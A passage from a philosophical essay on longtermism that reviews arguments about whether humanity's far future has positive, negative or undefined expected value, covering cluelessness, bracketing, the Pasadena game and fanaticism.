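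General tendencies can be easier to predict than particular events. Nobody can forecast the weather in Oslo on a given day ten years from now, but January there will almost certainly be colder than July. Optimists could say that people's tendency to pursue what they find good is similarly predictable. But we trust the prediction about January because we have observed many past years, and we have no such record for far futures. Nobody could check a forecast of the future's sign until the end of history, either.

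Longtermists sometimes reply that they needn't forecast so far ahead, because an event in the near future might settle what happens for a very long time. Extinction is the clearest example. But to compare extinction with survival, we would need to know what would follow each, and what would follow survival is much harder to predict unless some other event soon settles that too.

The forecasting evidence counts against confident optimism and confident pessimism alike. It doesn't tell us what credence to have instead.

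### Equal probabilities or a range

Someone who knows nothing about whether the future will be good or bad could give each a probability of 50%. This follows from the principle of indifference, under which we divide our credence equally among possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Kruus argues that, for someone entirely ignorant of how good or bad the distant future will be, every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia as its counterpart. Good and bad then cancel out, and the future's expected value is zero, assuming it has one.

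On this view, the far future gives us no reason to prefer survival or extinction, so we can choose between them by their nearer effects. Extinction would take about 50 years of life from each of the eight billion people alive now, or 4 × 10¹¹ life-years in total. Kruus uses this figure to replace the original 10¹⁶ life-years in the model of biosecurity spending that Thorstad also examined. Each life-year saved then costs 25,000 times as much. On five of the model's six estimates, the spending does worse than the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100.

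This conclusion changes if the probability of a good future is even slightly above 50%. Kruus finds that 50.1% is enough to make the biosecurity spending better than the charities on most of the estimates. Suppose there is a 50.1% chance that all 10¹⁶ future life-years will be good and a 49.9% chance that they will all be equally bad. Their expected value is 0.002 × 10¹⁶, or 2 × 10¹³ good life-years, which is fifty times what people alive now would lose. So someone who relies on indifference must be confident that the right credence is 50% rather than 50.1%, and ignorance about the future gives little support for such a precise claim.

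If good and bad futures are equally likely, the expected value is zero only if the good futures are as good as the bad ones are bad. Someone who gives suffering extra weight will get a negative value.

Another response is to have an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. Kollin and colleagues argue that any single number would be arbitrary and that a range better reflects evidence compatible with many probabilities. They count one option as better than another only if no probability in the range makes it worse and at least one makes it better. Under a rule called Maximality, an option is permissible unless another available option is better.

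Suppose that a good future is worth +V, a bad one −V and extinction 0, and that the probability of a good future if humanity survives is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected value of survival then ranges from −0.2V (0.4V − 0.6V) to +0.4V (0.7V − 0.3V).

| | Probability of good is exactly 0.5 | Probability of good is between 0.4 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of survival | 0 | −0.2V to +0.4V |
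| Survival compared with extinction | Equally good | Neither better, worse nor equal |
| Survival with a small certain benefit added | Better than extinction | Still neither better, worse nor equal |
| Gain from moving one percentage point from bad to good | 0.02V | 0.02V |

Judged only by consequences, both responses permit favouring either survival or extinction. They differ when a small benefit is added, such as saving the people alive now. That benefit is enough to make survival better if the probabilities are equal, but usually not if there is a range of probabilities. If V is 10¹⁶ life-years, saving 4 × 10¹¹ life-years makes survival better under a range only if the lowest probability in it is at least 49.998%.

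Other rules for imprecise credences are less permissive, but they disagree. One rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the example this favours extinction, whose expected value is 0, while survival's could be as low as −0.2V. Another is to minimise the most one could lose in expectation by choosing wrongly. This favours survival, since the most one could lose is 0.2V by choosing survival and 0.4V by choosing extinction.

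Under either response, it is still worth moving probability from the bad future to the good one, provided we know how to do it.

### Whether evolution explains optimism

Many people who have studied the arguments still feel that survival is probably good. Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, asks why anyone should trust that feeling. Two well-informed people can agree on every relevant argument and reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the arguments differently. Buhler calls these weighings judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. His argument is:

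1. Beliefs about which actions improve the long-term future depend on judgement calls.
2. Evolution has never selected, even indirectly, against people who make these particular calls badly.
3. So nobody is justified in having a definite view about which actions improve the long-term future.

Predicting whether the far future will be good or bad takes judgement calls, as does forecasting an election. But Buhler points out that some election forecasters have good records, and presumably our ancestors were more likely to survive if they could sense which way social forces were moving, while nobody's survival has depended on being right about the next million years.

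This argument counts equally against optimists and pessimists. Buhler's *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* makes a narrower version against optimists. People who felt hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children and tried harder to survive, whether or not the future would be good. If natural selection for such attitudes explains why people favour survival, their intuitions are poor evidence that survival is good. Buhler adds that this doesn't support pessimism, since a reason to give up a belief isn't a reason to adopt its opposite.

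One commenter replies that pessimism is just as easy to explain away, because expecting the worst can alert people to dangers that optimists miss. The commenter also observes that Buhler hasn't shown that attitudes to the long-term future are heritable. And many people see no need to create more happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had made us want a larger humanity. Buhler answers that believing humanity should survive and grow must favour reproduction more than believing the opposite.

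He is probably right about the belief that there should be fewer people, since evolution would hardly encourage it. But pessimists usually reach that belief because they expect a lot of suffering or give it great weight, and evolution may well have made people too alert to suffering and danger. So the narrower argument applies to pessimism too. If it didn't, it would matter more than Buhler suggests, because someone who discarded their intuitions in favour of survival but kept those against it would lower their estimate of the future's value.

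The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects to the whole strategy. Evolution also disposes us to believe that pain is bad, but that is no reason to doubt that belief. In his view, we can't tell which sources of philosophical belief are reliable without first deciding which of those beliefs are true. This is a good reply for moral questions, such as whether happy lives make the world better. It is less convincing for factual questions, such as how often powerful agents will carry out threats, because there we would normally want some evidence that people's intuitions respond to the facts.

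### Consequences nobody has thought of

Even a range of probabilities requires some idea of what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that our ideas about this are too incomplete to support comparisons. He uses "unawareness" to mean that we haven't thought of some possible consequences and can describe others only vaguely. For example, "Misaligned AIs take over" covers many futures of very different value, so any single value for it would be arbitrary.

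DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a later summary of his case, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
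3. Our understanding is that vague for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. This goes much further than doubt about the future's sign. An optimist and a pessimist could still agree to make a bad future less likely, but if the third premise is true, nobody can tell which projects would do that. Kollin and colleagues repeat examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich of how attempts to help could backfire. Reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

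A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out, because they are as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should change what we expect of the ones we haven't discovered, so the effects would no longer cancel. A commenter found this encouraging, because if discoveries reveal which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries point in several directions and that it is unclear how to weigh them.

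Brian Tomasik suggests using the considerations we know about as a guide to those we don't. For example, nearly all known considerations count against starting fights with strangers, so most undiscovered ones probably do too. Buhler replies that the known considerations may not be typical, since someone who already dislikes fighting will find it easier to think of reasons against it. He thinks we can condemn such fights without claiming to know their total effects over all time.

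The third premise is the easiest to doubt. According to DiGiovanni, Ngo points out that we also rely on vague models and overlook things in ordinary decisions, but usually aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni thinks a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. That is a reasonable test, but applying it also takes judgement. Asked whether people are always clueless about the impartial good, he said they probably are at present when comparing any two actions, but that much more evidence might change this. He also stresses that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide us.

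### Whether best guesses beat chance

Many people would say we should act on our best guess. DiGiovanni quotes the critic Lewis, who argues that people's guesses about hard geopolitical questions do better than chance, so similar thinking should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good. Even slight accuracy would be enough. If a guess about whether survival is good has a 51% chance of being right, and the stakes are V either way, acting on it gains 0.51V − 0.49V, or 0.02V, in expectation. If guesses are no better than a coin toss, the expected gain is zero.

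DiGiovanni replies that the guesses could be worse than a coin toss. The factors that determine which considerations occur to people might push their intuitions in the wrong direction, and nobody has directly tested whether those intuitions are accurate. Suppose a right guess gains V and a wrong one loses V. If the chance of being right is somewhere between 45% and 55%, the expected result of acting on the guess is between −0.1V and +0.1V, so we still don't know whether it is positive or negative. Guessing how reliable the first guess is would raise the same problem.

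Some people defend best guesses more generally, on the grounds that using precise probabilities leads to better decisions. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Clifton and DiGiovanni consider four things that "better" might mean here, and argue that none of them settles what to believe:

- It might mean avoiding a series of choices that is certain to leave one worse off than another would. But people can avoid this with many different sets of probabilities, and even with imprecise ones.
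- It might mean that results improve over time as people keep using the methods that work. But nobody observes the far future's results, and a disastrous mistake may leave no chance to try again.
- It might mean having worked in the past. But past success is relevant only if whatever produced it will also operate in the new case, and deciding that takes further assumptions.
- It might mean giving verdicts that seem right before any theorising. But if consequences are what make an action good, an intuition about the verdict can't replace an assessment of the consequences.

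Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people also need principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that they accept for reasons other than performance. Where such principles don't settle a question, they favour suspending judgement. One commenter objected that even these principles are pragmatic, because we would abandon any that kept leading us to wrong conclusions. That may be true of predictions we can check, but we can't check predictions about the far future's value.

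Lewis's reply is much stronger for the next election than for the next million years, because the record he appeals to comes from short-range questions and accuracy declines over longer ranges. Still, a weak record of success is some evidence that the guesses are better than chance, and the mere possibility that they are systematically wrong doesn't cancel that evidence. The remaining disagreement is about whether such weak evidence can justify leaning one way or leaves the question open.

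Chappell thinks suspending judgement is no safer by default, because it can mean failing to form a good judgement when one could and should have. He considers credences unfit to guide important decisions if they leave open whether it would be bad for everyone to die. Another commenter thought this made agnosticism sound stranger than it is, because agnostics accept that death is bad for those who die and are unsure only whether it would be bad if nobody came after them.

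### Setting unknowable effects aside

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, a way to act without a best guess. We set aside the effects we are clueless about and base the decision on the rest. In the charity example, the donor can't tell which donation is better for future generations, so bracketing excludes them. The remaining comparison is between a child's life, worth 10, and a wish, worth 1, so the donor should choose the malaria nets.

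Bottom-up bracketing, one of two proposed versions, removes each beneficiary for whom the comparison is unclear, then adds up the effects on everyone else. This can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives 1 to Dora and 10 to either Emil or Fay, depending on an event whose probability nobody knows. Option B gives nothing to Dora and 20 to whichever of Emil and Fay would miss out under A. Option B is certain to produce more in total, 20 against 11. But since it is unclear which option is better for Emil and which is better for Fay, bottom-up bracketing removes them both and ranks A higher because Dora, the only person left, does better under it.

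Top-down bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues prefer, is based on the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here, the largest such group is all three people, so the method recommends B. In the charity example, it is the two children, so the method still recommends the malaria nets.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near future, since we are generally more clueless about effects on later generations. Applied to extinction, bracketing would favour survival because of what people alive now stand to lose. Kruus gets much the same result from equal probabilities of a good and a bad future. Raising the probability of a good future to 50.1% would change Kruus's result, but it wouldn't change the bracketing result unless the evidence became good enough to end the cluelessness.

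One objection is that both versions of bracketing can rank options in a circle. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, when the unclear effects are set aside, even though C is better than A when all effects are counted. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time could make a series of trades and end up with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues respond by comparing whole plans instead of single steps, and ruling out any plan that leads to a clearly worse result than another available plan.

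A harder problem is how to divide up the effects. DiGiovanni, one of the paper's authors, thinks the way we group the effects we can weigh is arbitrary. Suppose the donor treats the child saved from malaria and all future generations as a single group. The comparison for that group is unclear, so bracketing sets the whole group aside. That leaves only the sick child's wish, so the donor should fund the wish. Kollin and colleagues avoid this case by requiring small enough units, such as short episodes in one person's life or small regions of space and time, but they leave open which kind of unit to use.

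DiGiovanni applies a similar idea to moral theories in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). On this approach, we set aside moral views that leave us clueless, rather than some of an action's effects, and act on the views that still give guidance. Someone who can't tell whether survival has better total consequences than extinction could then act on other moral commitments, such as a duty not to kill or a special concern for people alive now.

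## Whether the expected value exists at all

Cluelessness comes from not knowing what probabilities to use, but the far future might have no expected value even if we knew them exactly. Some gambles have no expected value, not even zero, although every possible payoff is finite and has a known probability. If the future is such a gamble, the question of whether its expected value is positive or negative has no answer.

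### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing Expectations*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
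| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 |

The expected value should be the sum of the last column, continued forever. In the order of the tosses, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. But suppose we add four losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/3 − 1/10 − 1/12 − 1/14 − 1/16 + …

This series uses every term exactly once, and it approaches 0. With nine losses after each gain, the sum approaches about −0.41.

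The order matters because the gains alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) grow without limit, and so do the losses. This lets us reach any total by reordering the terms. To reach 100, for example, we could add gains until the sum passes 100, add losses until it drops below, and keep alternating. We would never run out of either, and because the terms keep shrinking, the sum would approach 100.

Nover and Hájek deny that any order is privileged, including the order of the tosses, which may seem natural. The player receives only one of the payoffs, not a sequence of them. We could also replace the coin with a wheel whose slices cover 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its edge, each marked with the matching payoff. The gamble would be the same, but no slice would come first. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007) argues instead that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order. This is more plausible for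 the coin than for the wheel, or for the future, whose possible histories have no obvious order.

The older St. Petersburg game pays 2ⁿ and has no losses, so every term is +1 and the expected value is infinite whatever order the terms are added in. Paying millions to play seems absurd, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes, but expected value theory can at least rank the game above any finite prize. It can't rank the Pasadena game against anything, including the Altadena game, which adds a dollar to every payoff and is obviously better. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms of decision theory are consistent with any finite values for these games, even values that put Pasadena above Altadena.

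The philosopher Mark Colyvan objected that the choice of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. He proposed supplementing expected value with dominance, the rule that an option is better if it does better whatever happens. In *Perplexing Expectations* (2006), Hájek and Nover reply that the choice is well posed. Dominance ranks Altadena above Pasadena, but it doesn't settle whether to play Pasadena or decline.

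A gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the Pasadena game, and otherwise nothing, also has no expected value. Dividing every term by a billion doesn't stop the total gains and total losses from growing without limit.

### The Cauchy distribution

The Cauchy distribution raises the same problem for a gamble whose result v can be any number. Its probability density, 1/(π(1 + v²)), is a bell-shaped curve centred on 0. Half the time the result is between −1 and 1, but extreme results are much more common than under an ordinary bell curve. When M is large, the chance of a result further than M from 0 is about 0.64/M, so a result further than 10M from 0 is only about ten times less likely.

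The values between 0 and M contribute ln(1 + M²)/(2π) to the expected value, which grows without limit as M grows. The negative values contribute a loss that grows the same way. The total therefore depends on how we choose the cutoffs. If we ignore everything outside −M to M and let M grow, we get 0 because the curve is symmetric, but if we ignore everything outside −M to 2M, the answer approaches about 0.22. Repeating the gamble doesn't help, because the average of a million plays has the same distribution as a single play.

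### Whether the future is like this

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that a similar problem affects every real decision. He considers someone who values lives equally no matter when they occur, adds up their value, and ranks options by expected value. If the total value of the future has no expected value, this person can't rank any option above any other, or even call two identical options equally good.

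One of his arguments is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game with moral stakes, and any probability of this above zero is enough to leave the expected value undefined. He doesn't find this argument decisive, because people may know that no such game will ever take place. The laws of physics might rule it out, for example.

Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of life after some distant date, beyond which we can make no specific predictions. Life exists in isolated clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. Each cluster has a constant chance per year of dying out and a constant chance of founding another, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. The amount of life is the sum of the years that each cluster lasts. He assumes at first that a year of a cluster's existence is equally likely to be good or bad on average, and by the same amount.

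A disaster in one isolated cluster can't spread to the others, so a civilisation that happens to acquire many clusters may last an extremely long time. Wilkinson approximates the resulting distribution with what he calls the Aquila game, whose probability density is proportional to 1/(b + |v|^1.5), where b is a positive constant. Extreme values are even more common than in the Cauchy distribution, since exceeding a limit a hundred times as large is only ten times less likely. The expected value is undefined, even if good futures are more likely than bad ones or the model is just one of many that someone takes seriously.

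The cluster model supports this conclusion less directly than Wilkinson suggests. His formula gives the Aquila game's tails only if founding and dying out are exactly equally likely. If dying out is more likely, the expected amount of life is finite. For example, if its chance is higher by 0.01 per year, the expected total for one cluster and its descendants is 100 cluster-years. If founding is more likely, life may never die out, in which case the total is infinite. The probability of this is one half if founding is twice as likely as dying out. But Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside, and the average over the remaining outcomes is finite.

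Uncertainty about the two rates can bring the problem back. Suppose we are sure that dying out is more likely, but we spread our credence evenly over differences from 0 to 0.01 per year. Differences between 0.001 and 0.01 add about 230 cluster-years to the expected total. Differences between 0.0001 and 0.001 are ten times less likely, but life lasts ten times as long on average, so they add another 230. Each further tenfold decrease adds the same amount, so the expected total is infinite. If that life is equally likely to be good or bad, its value has tails like those of the Cauchy distribution, and its expected value is undefined. The argument therefore needs real uncertainty about whether the two rates are very close, but they don't have to be exactly equal.

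### Finite resources and limits on value

One objection is that resources are finite, so growth can't continue forever. Wilkinson replies that we don't know this, and that his model doesn't require eternal exponential growth, because an infinite total has zero probability in the Aquila game. He is right about the model, since the expected number of clusters stays constant when the two rates are equal.

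But the model requires that the number of clusters have no upper limit. Suppose there could never be more clusters than the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, and each cluster always had at least some fixed, independent chance of dying out in a given year. The chance of all of them dying out that year could then never fall below some tiny minimum, so the expected amount of life would be finite. Wilkinson uses the expansion of the universe to explain why clusters become isolated, but expansion also makes such a limit more plausible because it carries unsettled galaxies out of reach. He suggests that our descendants might escape the limit by creating new universes, which he says some physicists regard as possible. This is far more speculative than settling other galaxies.

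The expected value can also be undefined even if every possible future is finite. Suppose resources allow 2 units of life with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on, and that life always uses everything available. The amount of life is certain to be finite, but its expected size is infinite. If that life is equally likely to be all good or all bad, the expected value is undefined. To avoid this, we would need to be certain of some maximum, or our credence in larger limits would have to fall fast enough to offset their size.

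Wilkinson's argument therefore needs only some credence above zero that no limit exists. He likewise answers the worry that a single disaster could strike every cluster at once by saying we should have some credence that no such disaster is physically possible. This argument is serious because it is hard to be completely certain about physics over unlimited time, but it may make every decision depend on a credence of, say, 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in speculative physics. Wilkinson allows that someone might know that nobody will ever play the Pasadena game, and a critic could similarly claim to know that growth has a limit. Wilkinson thinks ruling out long survival would be much more overconfident, but long survival doesn't give his result without unlimited growth.

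A limit on value works more reliably. If no history could be worth more than B or less than −B, the expected value always exists and lies between −B and B, however large the future is. The limit must apply in both directions, because if value is capped only from above, the Aquila game's expected value is negative infinity. The total view sets no limit in either direction, and Nover and Hájek reject bounded utility as a solution to the Pasadena game.

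Wilkinson also considers risk-sensitive theories that give each further unit of value less weight as outcomes become more extreme. His example takes the square root of an outcome's size and keeps its sign. This turns the Aquila game's tails into Cauchy tails, so the expectation is still undefined, but a cube root would make it defined.

### Extending expected value

Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory rather than replace it. He argues that an adequate extension should rank identical options equally and favour saving a life now if nothing else changes. It should also be able to compare options that change how likely humanity is to survive, how likely the future is to be good, or both.

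Two earlier proposals fail this test. One is Easwaran's weak expectation, the value that the average result becomes very likely to approach as a gamble is repeated. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, although Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and Choiceworthiness*, argues that weak expectations may be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. The Aquila game has no weak expectation. Its tails are so heavy that the average result becomes more spread out as the number of plays increases, although Wilkinson writes that it stays as spread out as the result of a single play.

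Colyvan's relative expectation compares two options by matching their outcomes at each percentile, median with median and so on, and averaging the differences. If one option is the Aquila game and the other is the same game with a life saved, every difference equals the value of that life, so the second option is better. But if we compare the Aquila game with certain extinction, worth 0, the differences are the values of the game itself, and their average is undefined. The same problem arises whenever two options give different chances of survival.

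Wilkinson accepts that one earlier proposal, Christopher Meacham's 2019 theory, can make all the required comparisons, but he focuses on his own method, invariant value, which he introduced in *Flummoxing Expectations* (2024). It removes an equal share of probability from the best and worst ends of a gamble, averages what remains, and takes the limit of that average as the removed share shrinks to zero. This gives ln 2 for the Pasadena game and 0 for both the Cauchy distribution and the Aquila game. To compare options with no finite invariant value, Wilkinson matches their outcomes by percentile, as Colyvan does, and applies the same procedure to the differences.

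The result depends on removing equal shares from the top and bottom, which might seem arbitrary. Removing twice as much from the bottom of the Cauchy distribution as from the top would give about 0.22 instead of 0. Wilkinson answers that only equal shares always give a symmetric gamble the value at its centre. This is a good reason for anyone who already thinks a symmetric gamble's gains and losses should cancel out.

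The extension makes comparisons possible, but it also makes the stakes infinite. Let G be the probability that humanity survives and the future is good, and B the probability that it survives and the future is bad. Assume the amount of life follows the Aquila pattern in both cases. After we remove a small share ε from each end, the remaining average is roughly proportional to (G² − B²)/ε. If G is 0.6 and B is 0.4, this average grows without limit as ε shrinks. Any increase in the chance of survival, however small, is then worth more than saving any finite number of people alive today. Wilkinson recognizes that this is counterintuitive, but suspects that no faithful extension of expected value can avoid it.

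If B is greater than G, survival is infinitely bad. The sign also depends on how much suffering counts. If bad futures count k times as much as good ones, we compare G² with k × B². With the same probabilities, survival is infinitely good when k is 2 and infinitely bad when k is 3. Someone whose imprecise credence in a good future, given survival, runs from 45% to 55% couldn't rule out either sign.

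Another drawback of invariant value is that it violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Wilkinson admits this, but cites his own proof that any theory that satisfies Independence must violate some other very plausible condition.

When value has a limit, the method can also reverse the ranking that ordinary expected value gives. Suppose plan X makes survival more likely, while plan Y makes the future better if humanity survives.

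| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that the future is good, given survival | 60% | 62% |
| G | 0.48 | 0.434 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.266 |
| G − B | 0.160 | 0.168 |
| G² − B² | 0.128 | 0.118 |

If the values of the best and worst futures have equal and opposite limits, however large, expected value is proportional to G − B, so plan Y is better. Without any limits, invariant value depends on G² − B², so plan X is infinitely better. Removing limits that could already be arbitrarily large does not seem like a good reason to reverse the choice. People who accept Wilkinson's model therefore have reason to doubt his extension for choices between making survival more likely and making the future better.

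## The case for pursuing tiny chances of enormous value

A tiny chance of saving the future can outweigh every benefit to people alive today, even if the value at stake is finite. On the total view, there is no limit to how good a future could be, so if we judge options by expected value, a good enough future makes up for any probability above zero, however small. Philosophers call this conclusion fanaticism. Many treat it as a reason to give up expected value, but some arguments for fanaticism don't rely on expected value.

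### A sure life against a long shot

Fanaticism is the thesis that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than a given guaranteed good if the prize is large enough. Formally, for every finite value v and every probability ε above zero, there is a finite value V such that a probability ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

A fanatic needn't accept every long shot, because the prize needed to justify a gamble can depend on its probability. By expected value, a probability ε of gaining V is better than gaining v for certain only if V is more than v/ε. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion people is worth only 0.001 lives, so saving one person for certain is better. The same chance of saving two trillion people is worth two lives, so it is better than saving one person for certain.

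Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, illustrates the thesis with a case he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, our descendants might use positronium to run minds forever. There is a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, that this donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives that would otherwise never exist.

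The research has the higher expected value, and still would if the bednets saved a billion people. The prize doesn't have to be infinite. A fanatic would choose the same chance of some enormous finite number of lives over the bednets, and infinitely many lives would be better still.

Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd but distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These studies are good reasons to distrust intuitions about a 1% chance, but we can't infer from them what to think about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

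The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value gives better results only over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough for that. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so even fanatical gambles will eventually succeed if enough people take them. This works for one-in-a-million chances. But if each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had taken a separate 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance, the probability of even one success would be 1 in 10⁸⁹. Wilkinson thinks the world plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, and his reply works for chances this small only if something like that is true.

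### A thousand small steps

The simplest argument for fanaticism, which Wilkinson credits to Nick Beckstead, moves in small steps from saving one life for certain to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. Each step reduces the probability of success by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten.

| Step | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
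| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 2 | 98.01% | 100 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 500 | 0.66% | 10⁵⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Every step looks like an improvement. Anyone who thinks ten times as many lives isn't enough can make it a million times as many, or more. Betterness also seems to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. So the 0.004% chance is better than the sure life. More steps would bring the chance as close to zero as we like, and the same reasoning applies to any guaranteed good, so fanaticism is true.

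The argument requires that we can always cut the probability by a fixed proportion, here 1%, and make up for it with a larger prize. If the cuts had to keep shrinking, the probability might never fall below, say, one half. The argument doesn't require us to value a gamble at its expected value, so even a cautious person might accept every step. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to reject one of the steps than to accept the conclusion.

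### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that there are only three ways to respond. Every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be one of the following:

- Reckless. For any sure thing and any tiny probability, some finite prize makes that chance of it better. This is fanaticism under another name.
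- Timid. However strictly we define a slight cut in probability, there is a prize and a slight cut that no larger prize could make up for.
- Non-transitive. Some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

To prove this, we can build a chain of improvements like the one in the table for any theory that isn't timid. If the theory is also transitive, the end of the chain is better than the start, so the theory is reckless.

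Beckstead and Thomas illustrate recklessness with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

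Recklessness also makes some gambles better than any prize they could give. For any prize x₀, there must be a prize x₁ so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain, a prize x₂ so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. As in the St. Petersburg game, a gamble that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is then better than every prize on the list, so a player should be willing to exchange whatever they win for another play.

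The problem is worse with infinite prizes, because a reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. They could build a wonderful finite utopia, but if they are reckless they will probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value, and they will never be certain enough to stop. Today recklessness may make little practical difference, because helping our descendants to flourish is probably also the best way to help them find infinite value. But it would change our reasons for acting. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be to live until someone discovers how to give us infinite value, and the other harms of lung cancer would hardly matter by comparison.

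Timidity is hard to accept for a different reason. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and no number of lives would make up for cutting that chance to 9.9%. We then change the machine repeatedly. Each change makes it save ten times as many people as before in 9.9% of cases, and one fewer in the other 0.1%. After 1,000 changes, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody in the other 0.1% of cases. By assumption, this isn't better than the original machine, so for at least one of the changes, saving ten times as many people didn't make up for losing one life in a case 99 times less likely.

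If betterness isn't transitive, we can accept every step in the table and still prefer the sure life to the 0.004% chance. But then each of the 1,001 options is worse than some other, so someone choosing among them all has no best option. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think the problems with recklessness and timidity could reasonably make people more open to giving it up.

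Someone who thinks a timid theory is probably correct may still have to act recklessly. Suppose they handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and prefer an option whenever some theory they take seriously ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. If each of those theories also maximises expected utility, the person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one theory's utility function has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so any credence in a reckless theory makes the person reckless. Beckstead and Thomas recognize that this could equally be an objection to this treatment of moral uncertainty.

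### Changing the scale

Wilkinson argues that opponents of fanaticism also have to rank similar choices inconsistently or care absurdly about tiny differences in probability. Suppose they think a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. They might still prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹² people to saving one person for certain. If we multiply both numbers of people by 1,000, the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁵ people and saving 1,000 for certain, and they no longer prefer the gamble, even though the probabilities and the ratio of lives are the same. On the total view, the thousandth life is worth as much as the first, so it is hard to see why the scale should matter.

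They could avoid this inconsistency by never preferring the long shot, however small the sure benefit. But then, by the same step-by-step reasoning, there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower probability, however large, is better than any benefit at the higher one, however small. For example, the lower chance of creating 10¹⁰⁰⁰ blissful lives would be no better than the very slightly higher chance of giving someone one pleasant second.

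Someone who thinks value has an upper limit will accept that scale matters, because the same number of lives adds less value when the total is already close to the limit. This argument is therefore strongest against people who accept the total view and want to avoid fanaticism.

### Distant galaxies and ancient civilisations

Critics of average utilitarianism have long objected that it makes the value of having a child depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since those lives affect the average. People who reject fanaticism face similar problems.

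Beckstead and Thomas show this with an example involving a distant galaxy. Suppose no number of lives would make up for cutting the chance of creating 1,000 happy lives from 50.1% to 50%. In the table, each column is a possible state of the world, and nothing we do affects the distant galaxy.

| Happy lives | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant galaxy, whatever we do | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
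| Plan B, here | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
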